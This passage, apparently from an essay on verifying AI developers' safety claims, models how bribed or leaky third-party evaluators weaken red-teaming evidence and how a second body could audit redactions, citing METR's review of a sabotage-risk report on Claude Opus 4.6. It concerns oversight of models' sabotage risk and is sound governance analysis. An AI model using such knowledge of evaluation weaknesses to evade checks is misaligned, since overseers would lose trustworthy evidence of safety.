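Using two intermediaries makes a false report less likely and a leak more likely. In Kaur's imagined red-teaming campaign, a 10% chance that the host had bribed the third party to report a clean result would weaken the evidence as much as a 10% chance of altered answers, cutting the ratio in favour of a safe model from 9 to 4.8. If two bodies examine the same evidence and must agree, and the host's chances of bribing them are independent, the ratio rises to 8.3. But if each body also has a 10% chance of leaking the host's secrets, the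 chance of at least one leak rises from 10% to 19%. Both risks would be worse in practice if one intelligence service could reach both bodies in the same way.

The second body doesn't need to see everything, though. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 with access to the unredacted text, and judged whether the company's redactions were reasonable in scope and justification. The second body could similarly check the redactions in the first body's report to a rival. It would read only the passages the host had removed, and tell the rival whether they contained real secrets or merely embarrassing facts.
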